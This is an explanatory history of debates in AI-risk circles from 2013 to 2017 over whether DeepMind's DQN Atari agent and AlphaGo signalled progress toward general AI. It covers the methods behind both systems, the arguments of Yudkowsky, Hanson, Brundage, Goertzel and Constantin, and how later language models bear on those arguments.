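# Skeptical Readings of Deep Reinforcement Learning in AI-Risk Circles, 2013–2017

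## What did DQN and AlphaGo do, and who was arguing about them?

Deep reinforcement learning trains computer programs by combining two older techniques. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding its actions instead of showing it labelled examples. Deep learning trains neural networks, which are large stacks of simple arithmetic units, by adjusting the strengths of the connections between the units. Between 2013 and 2017, DeepMind, a London company, used the combination to produce programs that learned Atari video games from the picture on the screen, and then programs that beat the best human players at the board game Go.

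A small group of writers and organisations was already discussing the dangers of advanced AI. Some took DeepMind's results as a sign that general AI, a system with roughly human competence across most mental tasks, was closer than they had thought. Others thought the results showed very little about general AI, largely because of how the programs worked and what the published scores measured.

### Learning Atari games from the screen

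In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent receives an observation at each step, picks an action and gets back a number called the reward. Nobody tells it which action would have been right. In a video game, the reward is the change in the score. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) pointed out in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that thousands of steps can pass between an action and the points it earns.

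The best-known earlier success was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the early 1990s that reached superhuman strength through self-play, or training on games against itself. Researchers who tried the same method on chess, Go and checkers did less well, and Mnih and colleagues recall a widespread belief that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice push a program into positions it would not otherwise try. Theorists had also shown that Q-learning, the rule DeepMind would use, could diverge when combined with a neural network, with its estimates growing without bound instead of settling. Most researchers therefore kept to simpler estimators, often with hand-designed features.

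DeepMind's program did without such features. Its name, deep Q-network or DQN, comes from the quantity it estimates. Q(s, a) stands for the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible from then on. An agent that knew Q would have an easy life, since it would only need to pick the action with the highest value. Learning to play thus becomes learning to estimate Q, and in its simplest form the Q-learning update looks like this:

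$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right)$$

Here s is the current situation, a is the action the agent took, r is the immediate reward, and s′ is the next situation. a′ ranges over the actions available in s′, and "max" picks the highest estimate among them. The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how far the estimate moves, and the arrow means "replace the left side with the right side". The bracket contains the error, which is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better one that includes a step of real experience.

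Suppose the estimate for firing is 2, firing earns 1 point, and the best action in the next situation has an estimate of 3. With γ at 0.99, the better estimate for firing is 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97. With α at 0.1, the old estimate moves a tenth of the way there, from 2 to about 2.2. Over many games, value spreads backwards from the moments when points arrive to the earlier actions that led to them.

The update as written needs a table with an entry for every situation, which is hopeless for Atari, where almost every sequence of screens is new. DQN puts a neural network in the table's place. If θ (theta) stands for the network's weights, meaning its connection strengths, then training adjusts θ to shrink the squared error

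$$L(\theta) = \left( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^{-}) - Q(s,a;\theta) \right)^2$$

averaged over many stored experiences. The symbol θ⁻ is an older copy of the weights.

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (*Nature*, February 2015), describes the full method. The program shrinks each colour frame from 210 by 160 pixels to a grey image of 84 by 84 and stacks the last four, so that the input carries some information about movement. Three convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over the image, feed a layer of 512 units. The network then outputs an estimated Q for each possible joystick action, of which there are between 4 and 18 depending on the game. The agent chooses an action on every fourth frame and repeats it in between.

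The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. With probability ε (epsilon) it acts at random instead, because if it always followed its estimates, it might never discover that it had underrated an action. DeepMind started ε at 1, which is purely random play, lowered it to 0.1 over the first million frames, and kept it there for the rest of training.

Two further devices kept the learning stable. The program stores its experiences, each consisting of a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation, in a memory of the latest million frames, and it trains on random batches of 32. Without this "experience replay", the network would train on long runs of nearly identical frames. If the best move were left, for example, the training data would fill up with the left-hand side of the screen. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reported that performance collapsed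 when DeepMind switched replay off. The other device is the older copy of the weights, θ⁻, which the program refreshes only at intervals. An update that raises the estimate for one situation often raises the estimate for the next one too, and with it the target, so if the target came from the latest weights, the estimates could keep rising.

DeepMind set γ at 0.99, where 1 would mean no discounting. The agent made about fifteen decisions per second of play, so a reward 100 decisions (about seven seconds) away counted for about 37% of its value, and one twenty seconds away for about 5%.

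In the 2015 paper, DeepMind used the same network design, learning rule and settings for all 49 games, having chosen the settings through informal trials on five of them. The program received the screen, the score, the number of available actions and the number of lives left, but was not told what any button did. DeepMind trained a new network for each game, on 50 million frames or about 38 days of play, so each network was a single-game player. People emphasized either the shared method or the single-game networks, depending on whether they wanted to stress DQN's generality or its narrowness.

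### What "human-level" meant

Atari scores run on wildly different scales, so the team converted each one into a human-normalised score:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{program's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

The scale sets random play at 0% and a professional game tester at 100%. If random play earns 200 points, the tester 1,000 and the program 800, the program gets 75%. Mnih and colleagues described scores of 75% or more as comparable with a human's level. The tester had about two hours of practice on each game and played without sound for at most five minutes at a time, so 100% represents a skilled player after brief practice, not a record score. Because the scale has no upper limit, a program can average well over 100% across a set of games while scoring nothing on some of them, so people who followed the field looked at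 the median as well as the mean.

DQN reached at least 75% of the human tester's score on 29 of the 49 games, and it beat the best earlier reinforcement-learning results on 43. By that measure, it did best on *Video Pinball*, *Boxing* and *Breakout*. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the program learned to dig a tunnel at one side and send the ball behind the wall. It did worst on *Montezuma's Revenge*, which requires longer plans. The 2013 version was tested on only seven games, and it beat earlier methods on six and a human expert on three.

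Most later writers have not disputed that DQN was a real advance. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still describes learning actions directly from pixels as a major achievement. Mnih and colleagues made a larger claim in how they framed the work. They presented a single algorithm for many varied tasks as a central goal of general AI that had eluded earlier efforts, which gave readers reason to ask how much of that goal remained.

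### AlphaGo

Go is much too large for a program to examine every line of play. A typical position allows about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with roughly 35 and 80 in chess (Silver, Huang et al., 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). AlphaGo used two neural networks and a search procedure to reduce the number of lines it had to examine.

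AlphaGo's policy network assigns a probability to each legal move, and the program concentrates its search on the likely ones. A value network estimates who will win from a position, so the program doesn't have to play the game out to the end. Monte Carlo tree search looks ahead by sampling lines of play and averaging their results, taking more samples of the moves that have done well so far. DeepMind first trained the policy network on human games, then used self-play to strengthen it and to produce data for the value network.

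AlphaGo's networks closely resembled DQN's, but DQN chose each action by running the current frames through its network once, without looking ahead. AlphaGo could explore the consequences of a move before making it, because the rules of Go determine exactly what position follows. The October 2017 version, AlphaGo Zero, still searched ahead but learned without any human games.

The single-machine AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, and a version running on many machines beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, wrote that the program's most significant aspect was its use of general machine-learning techniques instead of hand-crafted rules. They hoped the same techniques might one day help with climate modelling and analysing disease.

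| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2013 | DeepMind posts the DQN preprint, with results on seven Atari games |
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind |
| February 2015 | *Nature* publishes the DQN paper, with results on 49 games |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo beats Fan Hui 5–0 behind closed doors |
| January 2016 | DeepMind announces the win over Fan Hui |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul |
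| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player |
| October 2017 | DeepMind publishes AlphaGo Zero |

Google's purchase of DeepMind drew attention to a company that few people outside the field knew. Google confirmed the deal to AFP without naming a price, and *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) repeated press estimates of $400 million to $500 million. Four researchers at the University of Tartu who were trying to rebuild DQN remarked that the preprint was almost all anyone knew about DeepMind. Their Robohub article, *Artificial General Intelligence that plays Atari video games* (2014), used the term "artificial general intelligence" in its title but conceded in the text that the advance toward general AI "might be a very small step".

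Taylor (2016) reports in *The Concept of ‘Cat Face’* that tens of millions of people watched AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol live. AlphaGo had played Fan Hui, a far weaker player, only five months earlier. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* also includes AlphaGo's win over Ke Jie, after which few people doubted that the best Go player was a machine.

### The AI-risk circles

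Most of the people in this debate knew one another, at least online. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley worked on the theory of how to make a very capable AI safe. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford studied large-scale risks to humanity, including AI. AI Impacts gathered evidence on how fast AI was likely to advance. Much of the debate took place on LessWrong, a community forum, and on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog.

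Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and started LessWrong, was the most prominent person alarmed by the results. After the Fan Hui announcement, he wrote that they made it look as though "Human neural intelligence is not that complicated". Readers discussed the passage in the LessWrong thread *How big a deal is this?* In March, Yudkowsky (2016) wrote about the Lee Sedol match in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*. He tied AlphaGo to the Atari program and argued that one company with one big insight had leapt past everybody else. He added a note that AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game had undercut at least part of what he had written.

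Hanson, an associate professor at George Mason University, had shared a blog with Yudkowsky and had been disagreeing with him for years. A book by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues, compiled by MIRI, collects their exchanges on "foom", the idea that one AI project might rapidly outgrow the abilities of the rest of the world. In his reply on AlphaGo, *How Different AGI Software*, Hanson argued that a Go program has a far narrower range of abilities than general AI would need.

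Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, was a milder skeptic. He thought AlphaGo was impressive but doubted that it was as sudden as people claimed. He also made numerical forecasts, which was rare in this debate. In early 2016, he extrapolated the trends in mean and median Atari scores and published the results.

Sarah Constantin, a mathematician in the LessWrong community who blogged about machine learning, doubted that existing deep learning methods would lead to general AI without some new idea. Ben Goertzel led OpenCog, an open-source attempt to build general AI, and had helped popularize the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He expected general AI to need several kinds of mechanism working together, including deep learning.

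LessWrong commenters, most of them under pseudonyms, also joined the argument. In the discussion below *[Link] AlphaGo* (2016), one called the win a big deal for Go but not "a very big deal for AGI", while another saw "another sign that AGI is near". Some commenters worked in machine learning, but one participant complained that too few people on the site knew current research well enough to base their opinions on it. The comments are worth reading for their arguments, which anyone can check, but they carry little weight as expert testimony.

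Most of the skeptics accepted that advanced AI could be dangerous, and many wanted people to work on the problem, but they doubted that a game-playing program had brought the danger nearer. Goertzel is the main exception, since he had also attacked MIRI's case that general AI would probably turn out badly unless somebody first solved the safety problem. Hanson told Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was then looking into AI risk, that economic growth might speed up enormously in the near future, but that a single superintelligent AI was very unlikely to be the cause (*A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016*, 2016). In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he still thought it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, partly because people would know more about the problem later.

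A modest amount of money was also at stake. MIRI depended partly on donations, and several LessWrong commenters argued over whether the news from DeepMind was a reason to give to it.

### How far should a Go program move anyone?

People in these circles framed the question as how much to "update", which means to change one's probability for a claim in light of evidence. The rule for updating is Bayes' theorem, which requires a starting probability, how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely it would be if the claim were false.

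Take the claim that general AI will arrive within twenty years, and suppose a reader gives it 20%. (All the numbers here are invented.) A program then beats a Go champion. The reader thinks there was a 60% chance of seeing that by now if general AI is near, and a 50% chance if it is far off, since Go might well yield to fast hardware and clever search in either case. The new probability is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.12}{0.52} \approx 23\%$$

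The evidence was about equally likely either way, so the reader's estimate barely changes. A commenter in *[Link] AlphaGo* took roughly this position, answering that the result should shift beliefs "very little in a sooner direction". Another reader, whose view is closer to Yudkowsky's, thinks such a program would have been very surprising if general AI were far off, and gives it a 10% chance in that case instead of 50%. The same calculation then gives 0.12 / 0.20, or 60%. Both readers began at 20% and accept the same facts about AlphaGo, so the gap between 23% and 60% comes entirely from their views on what it takes to play Go.

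The arithmetic also means that a skeptic who said AlphaGo's win was no evidence at all would have had to say the same about a defeat. Someone in the same discussion asked whether a long failure to beat humans at Go, despite much effort, would have been evidence that general AI was far away. If so, success had to be some evidence that it was closer. With the first reader's numbers, failure would have lowered the probability from 20% to about 17%. The average of the probabilities after success and after failure, weighted by their chances of 52% and 48%, is exactly 20%.

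## Did success at games show progress toward general intelligence?

On 27 January 2016, the day DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that the result was a sign that advanced AI might be close. AlphaGo's methods alarmed him more than its win did. In the same post, he dismissed self-driving cars as a sign, along with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

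Yudkowsky reasoned from the difference between Go and chess. The techniques that had worked for chess search through enormous numbers of continuations, and they do badly at Go. Human masters play Go largely by intuition, which he attributed to a learning procedure in the brain's cortex that generalizes well, meaning it also works on problems unlike the ones that shaped it. If deep learning could learn the same kind of intuition, and if a single network design could also learn dozens of old computer games, then researchers might be getting close to algorithms that generalize as the cortex does.

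He concluded that human intelligence looked less complicated than it might have been, because current algorithms seemed to be "touching on keystone, foundational aspects of it". He did not say that deep learning itself would lead to general AI. He also thought AlphaGo had come at least ten years early, which others disputed, and he named a sudden jump in machines' ability to write programs as a possible next sign.

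### "His argument proves too much"

One commenter in the LessWrong thread about AlphaGo replied that Yudkowsky's argument "proves too much", meaning that it would also establish something false. The commenter applied the reasoning to older programs. When programs first beat professionals at checkers and chess, people could have called searching through many combinations the foundation of intelligence and concluded that general AI needed only better rules of thumb. Mastery of chess should also have meant that Go was close, since Go players use the same cortex as chess players. The reasoning would have raised a false alarm then, and another when Go programs using Monte Carlo tree search reached a strong amateur level, since professionals use the same cortex as amateurs.

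Another commenter, who worked in machine learning, was unworried because of "AI history" and gave TD-Gammon as the example. This commenter also asked whether any evidence would stop Yudkowsky from urgently asking for money. Somebody replied that Yudkowsky had just named two famous achievements that he did not count as signs, so he was not treating everything as a sign.

Deep Blue is a weaker counterexample than TD-Gammon. Its builders hand-coded a great deal of chess expertise, so its win was weak evidence about machine learning, and Yudkowsky had already set it aside. Some AI researchers made a similar distinction. In Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (2016), a collection of expert reactions, one rated AlphaGo a more significant advance in AI methods than Deep Blue because it combined deep learning with search. The researcher noted that Deep Blue still led in absolute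 performance, having beaten the best human in the world.

TD-Gammon is harder to dismiss because it was also a neural network trained through self-play, and it became a very strong backgammon player more than twenty years before AlphaGo without general AI following. Yudkowsky's best answer would have been that TD-Gammon's method had disappointed on other games, whereas deep learning was now succeeding at image recognition, Atari and Go. His case would then depend on how broad those successes were.

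The commenter who had raised the "proves too much" objection thought the range was small, because Go, chess, checkers and Othello make up a tiny part of what people do with their minds. The commenter suggested that people find such games fascinating because they are so unlike everyday life. People also learn from single examples and in changing conditions, which neural networks of the time could not do without a lot of task-specific engineering. Another commenter called Go a toy problem because a Go program, unlike a self-driving car, doesn't have to deal with hardware, laws or the physical world. That commenter worried more about the commercial incentive to keep improving systems that act in the world.

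The main counter-reply drew on neuroscience. One commenter argued that the brain uses the same circuitry for vision, which takes up about 10% of the cortex, as for most other thinking. Neural networks were already very good at vision, and networks of the same kind were now playing Go, so the commenter concluded that superhuman performance at everything else should be getting near. The skeptic answered that a laptop also uses the same circuitry to run a spreadsheet and a video game, but that doesn't make the two programs equally easy to write.

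The other commenter accepted the comparison but drew the opposite lesson, arguing that it had been a key discovery that the cortex resembles a general-purpose computer rather than a chip built for one job. By this point the two agreed on more than they seemed to, but they differed on whether a general-purpose learner with enough experience will in effect write its own software, or whether researchers must first work out much of that software themselves. AlphaGo could not settle this, because its designers had given it a single well-defined game to learn.

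A third participant proposed that neural networks could now match or beat people at any well-specified task, given sufficient training data. Games fit this claim unusually well because a program can generate its own data by playing against itself. Critics complained that the word "sufficient" made the claim impossible to refute, since any failure could be blamed on too little data. They also pointed out that data can become outdated, so even a large set of figures from the 1950s may be of little use for understanding today's American economy. The participant conceded that the next challenge was to learn from less data and on less clearly specified tasks.

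The most useful comment for judging the argument later was conditional. Its writer thought AlphaGo was a significant step toward engineering general AI if general AI turned out to rest on large, fast neural networks, but probably not a big step if it needed some undiscovered "master algorithm".

### New games and new domains

Ben Goertzel had made a related objection to the Atari program a year earlier, when DeepMind published its results on 49 games. In *Google DeepMind's new Video Game AI*, he called the work "certainly cool" and good, solid deep reinforcement learning, but not a breakthrough. He argued that simple video games are so constrained that a system can master them while ignoring most of what a mind in the real world has to attend to.

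Goertzel also questioned what the 49 games showed about generality. Developers can tune a system to a whole domain without tuning it to any one game in that domain. All 49 games had a small screen, a joystick and a running score. DeepMind did this kind of tuning when it chose settings based on trials with five of the games. In Goertzel's view, a system would have to learn to cope with new domains, not only new games of a familiar type, before it really hit "a home run". He guessed that deep learning and deep reinforcement learning were "only a moderate-sized fraction" of what human-level thought requires.

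At the end of *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (February 2016), Miles Brundage granted that deep reinforcement learning was a fairly general method. Since 2013, researchers had applied it to robotics and dialogue as well as games, often with little adjustment by hand. But he wrote that the progress so far had mostly been in "general approaches for building narrow systems", and he did not think that this implied much progress toward general approaches for building general systems.

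DQN shows the difference because it used the same method for every game but trained a separate network for each. Adding a fiftieth skill meant training a fiftieth network, which would not benefit from what the others had learned. Brundage singled out transfer learning, in which a system uses what it learned on one task to do better at another, as the missing ingredient, and wrote that it had "yet to have its Atari/AlphaGo moment".

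In early 2017, Brundage gave a 70% probability to impressive progress in transfer learning by the end of the year. In his January 2018 review, he marked the forecast false after consulting an expert. He had also given a 95% probability that no broadly human-level AI would exist by the end of 2017, listing fluent all-purpose language and common-sense reasoning among the abilities that would still be missing. That forecast, which he called a freebie, came true.

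Brundage's distinction is a better answer to Yudkowsky than the chess comparison, because it holds even if Yudkowsky is right about methods. A person can believe that AlphaGo's techniques were general and still see a large gap between a technique that can produce many specialists and one that can produce a generalist. The distinction does not show how long that gap would take to close. Brundage himself found it difficult to say whether people should be surprised if Google soon announced a highly fluent personal assistant, trained on its massive datasets with the latest deep learning techniques.

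### Constantin's argument from concepts

Goertzel and Brundage had said that something was missing, and Constantin tried to identify it in *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet*, a blog post of February 2017. She argued against well-informed people who believed that bigger and better versions of existing deep learning systems would soon reach human-level thought. She believed that if human-level AI arrived within about a hundred years, it would come from a conceptual breakthrough and not merely from scaling up and gradually modifying existing methods.

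She gave examples of what she meant by "breakthrough." She counted neural networks, which she dated to 1957, and backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection in a network contributed to an error, as major advances. She first dated backpropagation to 1986, then corrected this to 1974. Her examples of minor advances were types of network: LSTMs (1997), which can retain information over long sequences; convolutional networks (1998), the kind used in DQN; and neural Turing machines (2016), which can read from and write to a separate memory. She thought it very unlikely that general AI could be built without at least a minor advance.

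Her argument starts from logic. Propositional logic joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not", so it can state that Socrates is mortal and that Plato is mortal. Predicate logic adds "for all" and "there exists", which allows a general claim:

$$\forall x \,\big(\text{Man}(x) \rightarrow \text{Mortal}(x)\big)$$

Humans can reason with general claims, such as "for every x, if x is a man, then x is mortal." Machine learning mostly makes predictions from examples. Constantin pointed out that 999 mortal men give good reason to expect the thousandth to be mortal too, but that prediction is different from the claim that every man is mortal.

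A textbook calculation that is not in her post shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a reasoner starts out treating every possible proportion of mortal men as equally likely, and then sees 999 men, all mortal. The probability that the next N men will all be mortal is

$$\frac{1000}{1000+N}$$

The probability that the next man is mortal is about 99.9%. The probability that the next million men are all mortal is about 0.1%, and it approaches zero as the number of men grows. The reasoner is therefore almost certain that the next man is mortal, but also that the rule "all men are mortal" is false. The usual fix is to give the rule some probability at the start, but a reasoner can do that only if it already has the idea of a man.

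Constantin thought this idea was the hard part. Suppose a system's basic data are 64-by-64-pixel images. Someone or something has to decide which of all possible images of that size count as men. If the system gets a better camera and the images grow to 128 by 128 pixels, the new set of images that count as men has to match the old one, and whatever the system believed about all men has to carry over.

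Constantin distinguished percepts from concepts. A percept is a cluster of data points that resemble one another by some measure, such as all the images whose pixels are close to those of a particular stick figure. A concept, such as "man", keeps its meaning when the raw data change. She believed that machine learning had percepts and that nobody knew how to give it concepts. She quoted the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who had written in 2014 that real objects "seldom wear unique identifiers", so a system has to infer from the pixels what things exist.

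Next she argued that neural networks could not get around the problem. A neural network, in her account, is a simplified probabilistic model. In the full version, every connection strength has a range of possible values with a probability for each, and the data D change those probabilities by Bayes' rule:

$$p(w \mid D) \;\propto\; p(D \mid w)\, p(w)$$

Here w is the full set of connection strengths, p(w) is their probability before the data arrive, p(D | w) is how likely the data would be with those strengths, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Ordinary training keeps only one setting of w, roughly the one that makes the data most likely, so neural networks are a restricted kind of probabilistic model. Nobody knew how to handle "for all" statements coherently with unrestricted probabilistic models, so she concluded that nobody knew how to do it with neural networks either.

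She allowed one exception, which a reader named Thomas Colthurst had pointed out. Some calculations that can fail in general probabilistic networks work in networks without loops, so the restricted models might be easier to work with.

This step has a gap, because it concerns what researchers know how to do, and a trained network can do things that its designers don't know how to program. DQN's designers, for example, did not need to know how to dig a tunnel in *Breakout* for it to learn to do so. Constantin addressed this gap. She considered whether a robot that learned to get around a room by reinforcement might end up with the concept of a chair, or even the rule that objects fall when dropped, but she was skeptical. She argued that convolutional networks succeed at vision partly because people already understood something about images, such as the fact that neighbouring points tend to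 look alike, and built that understanding into the design. She thought a system would probably need similar built-in knowledge to learn concepts.

She also drew an analogy to biology, where larger drug-screening programs and more molecular data had not reliably led to more successful drugs. She thought getting general AI "by accident" from very big networks was about as likely as getting a cure for cancer by accident from very big datasets.

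Constantin did not say that general AI was impossible or that narrow AI would be unimportant, and she mentioned approaches already under study that might lead to machines with concepts.

### Did networks already have concepts?

In April 2017 a LessWrong reader objected that Constantin had given little tangible evidence that networks learn no concepts. The reader argued that researchers' not knowing how to express concepts mathematically did not mean that a network could not learn them. The reader also asked what a network would have to do to surprise someone who held her view, and suggested three examples. With one image-generating network, researchers could add glasses to a face by adding and subtracting the lists of numbers that the network used to represent images. Another seemed to have learned that heads rotate, although it had been trained only on flat pictures. The third, which OpenAI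 had just announced, learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and one of its units turned out to track whether the review was favourable, although the network had not been trained to do this.

Someone replied that these features suited the task at hand and were useful elsewhere mostly by luck. Knowing whether a reviewer is pleased helps predict what the reviewer will write next, so it is not very surprising that a network learns to detect this. Constantin could also have called all three examples high-level percepts. The objector had foreseen that kind of answer and wanted people to name in advance the problems that only a system with concepts could solve. Otherwise, skeptics could decide after each success that the problem had never needed concepts. Constantin's post named no such problem, which is its main weakness as a forecast.

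### What language models did to the argument

The general systems came from predicting text, and commenters in the LessWrong thread of January 2016 were already discussing a small version of the method. Somebody had trained a small neural network solely to predict the next character in files of computer code. It produced text that looked like code but did not work. One commenter was amazed that a network that had never seen a program run could do even this, and guessed that networks able to write usable code were "not multiple decades" away. Another commenter noted that a simple lookup table that picks each character based on the previous twenty produces nearly as readable code. The network's main advantage was that it indented lines and matched brackets properly, which seemed very far from writing code with a purpose.

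The optimist was right about the timing. Within ten years, large networks were writing working software, the jump in programming ability that Yudkowsky had named as the next sign. But these networks were first trained to predict text, and they had learned mainly from text rather than from games.

*How did large language models get that way*, a LessWrong explainer, gives the usual account of why training a model to predict the next word works. Labelled examples are expensive, but the internet holds a huge amount of text, and each word can serve as the label for the text before it. To predict well across so much material, a model has to learn concepts and features that are also useful for other tasks. Developers then train the model further, partly by reinforcement learning, to follow instructions and solve problems.

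The general models of 2025 and 2026 closed most of the gap that Brundage had described. The same trained network can translate, write programs, explain a legal document and discuss a photograph. Goertzel was right that the Atari results did not show this generality. His guess about the remaining ingredients has proved less accurate. Developers do attach search engines and other tools to language models, but deep learning supplies far more than a moderate share of the models' abilities.

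Constantin's claim about concepts has also held up poorly. By her definition, a concept stays the same when the raw data changes. Current models can recognise a man in images of many sizes and in text in dozens of languages, and they carry information about men between images and text. They also handle "for all" and "there exists". They now write computer-checked mathematical proofs at research level, which requires using both correctly. Their designers did not rely on a theory of how concepts work to achieve this.

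The models' uneven abilities still give her skepticism some support. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes tools that excel at some problems and fail surprisingly on others that look similar, whereas a person's skill at one task often predicts their skill at the next. The article quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who said in late 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea that AI climbs a single scale toward the human level and then passes it. They expect AI to keep combining superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others.

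In 2017 Constantin doubted that big networks would become as capable as they have without a theory of concepts behind them, but they did. A defender could still say that a system which solves one problem and fails a nearly identical one has only very good percepts, and that may be true of some failures.

### Was the transformer the breakthrough?

Constantin had predicted that general AI would need a breakthrough, and one candidate appeared four months after her post. In June 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models. Earlier language networks usually read a text one word at a time and kept a running summary, which tended to lose information about early words. A transformer that generates text can process each word using every word before it directly, and it learns how much weight to give each one. During training, it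 can also process all the words of a passage at once, which suits modern chips and makes very large networks practical.

Going by Constantin's own examples, the transformer was a minor advance. She had classed LSTMs and convolutional networks as minor, and the transformer is also a type of network trained by backpropagation. *You Could've Invented Transformers*, by Gwern, proposes a tutorial that would reach the design by logical steps from n-gram models, which predict the next word by counting short runs of words. If that can be done, the transformer is a series of sensible improvements to an old idea. Gwern admits that existing tutorials can make it look as if it had "dropped out of the sky", but that may be only because they skip the steps.

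There is a better case for calling large-scale text training a major advance. Backpropagation gave researchers a way to adjust a network but not a task to train it on. Text prediction is a single task that touches on almost everything people write about, and training on it produced the generality that 49 Atari networks had lacked. One could reasonably rank large-scale text training beside backpropagation for what it made possible.

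Predicting the next word was not a new idea in February 2017. N-gram models had done it for decades, and the code-writing network in the LessWrong thread and OpenAI's review-reading network had both learned by predicting the next character. Later models mainly used far more text, far larger networks and a better architecture, which is close to the scaling and incremental modification that Constantin had said would not be enough. Ranking advances by their results also makes her prediction very hard to prove wrong, since any method that led to general AI would count as a breakthrough once it had worked.

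So the minor reading fits her examples better. If today's models count as general in her sense, then on that reading she was right that existing designs needed at least a minor advance, but wrong that general systems would require a major one. She was writing about human-level thought or better, and someone who thinks the models' uneven abilities fall short of that can still believe a major advance is needed.

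Constantin has since changed her view. Her April 2023 essay *Why I Am Not an AI Doomer* still predicted that AI with its own goals was more than ten years away. One of her reasons, close to the 2017 argument, was her doubt that a system could keep its goals when its way of dividing up the world changed. In *Rethinking AI*, published in 2024, she withdrew that essay as written. It had rested mostly on doubt that machine learning was on track to acquire the "special sauce" of human intelligence, and she no longer had that doubt. She now thought the industry would eventually build minds as fully intelligent as ours.

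Much of her explanation was that she had assumed researchers with unusual ideas would get no funding and companies would avoid hard, expensive projects such as robots trained by AI, and had seen both assumptions fail. She still wrote of advances beyond what "blind" scaling could offer, and still thought that no current model had the goal-seeking of humans and other mammals. But she now expected that if a better method was needed, someone would get the money to try it.

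## Did it matter that the systems needed so much practice?

In 2016 there was no agreed test for whether a network had concepts, but anyone could measure how much practice it needed. DQN needed weeks of play to learn games that people pick up in an afternoon. Several skeptics concluded that it lacked something central to intelligence.

The skeptics were talking about sample efficiency, or how well a system performs for a given amount of experience. People learn a new video game in minutes or hours, and they can often recognise a new kind of object after seeing one example. The deep learning systems of the time needed hundreds or thousands of times as much experience. If intelligence is largely the ability to cope with situations one has had little chance to practise, a skill that a system gains only after weeks of practice may be something other than intelligence.

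Hardly anyone disputed that the programs learned slowly. People disagreed about what this implied, because slow learning could result from a poor learning procedure or from a good one that started with no knowledge.

### DQN's 38 days

Mnih and colleagues gave DQN's training as 50 million frames per game, while other papers give 200 million frames for the same training. Both figures are right. DQN chose an action on every fourth frame, so the 50 million frames on which it acted span 200 million frames of the game. Atari games run at 60 frames per second, which gives

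$$\frac{200{,}000{,}000}{60 \times 3600} \approx 926 \text{ hours} \approx 38.6 \text{ days}$$

of play for each game. The human tester practised each game for about two hours, so DQN had more than 450 times as much. Experience replay adds further repetition but no new experience.

### Frostbite

The best-known use of these figures came from cognitive scientists outside the AI-risk circles. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake, Ullman and colleagues chose the Atari game *Frostbite* as a challenge for AI. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. Each white floe adds a piece to the igloo, then turns blue and no longer counts. The player must avoid bears, birds and the water, and reach the finished igloo before time runs out.

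After its 924 hours of play (by their count), DQN scored less than 10% of the tester's score. Researchers had improved DQN by early 2016, and a version that replayed its memories more selectively reached 83%. Another, which also had a better network design, reached 96%. But these versions learned slowly too. Lake and colleagues read the following points off the learning curve of the 83% version:

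| Hours of play | Share of the tester's score |
|---|---|
| 2 | under 3.5% |
| 116 | 19% |
| 231 | 46% |
| 924 | 83% |

These figures are plain fractions of the tester's score, so random play scores about 1.5% instead of the 0% it would get on the human-normalised scale. After two hours, when the tester had finished practising, the program was barely better than random.

Two of the researchers, Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, then tried the game, on which the tester had averaged 4,335 points. Each first watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube. Ullman scored 3,520 after about five minutes of practice and 7,810 after fifteen. Tenenbaum scored 4,060 after about five minutes and 6,710 after no more than twenty.

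This was an informal experiment with two players, and it compared single games with the tester's average over 30. *Frostbite* was also one of DQN's bad games, whereas DQN reached what DeepMind called human level on 29 of the 49 games. The choice of *Frostbite* therefore exaggerates the gap in final scores, but not the gap in practice time, because DQN had the same 38 days of practice on every game.

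Lake and colleagues thought the two learning curves differed so much because people and DQN were learning different things. A person who looks at *Frostbite* sees objects, guesses that the small figure is trying to get somewhere, and assumes that a bear is dangerous. Within minutes the person has a rough theory of how the game works and can use it to pursue goals that the score does not reward. Lake and colleagues' examples included getting the lowest possible score, touching every floe exactly once, and beating a friend by only a little so as not to embarrass them. DQN had learned which joystick movements tend to lead to points, and would have needed more training to pursue a new goal.

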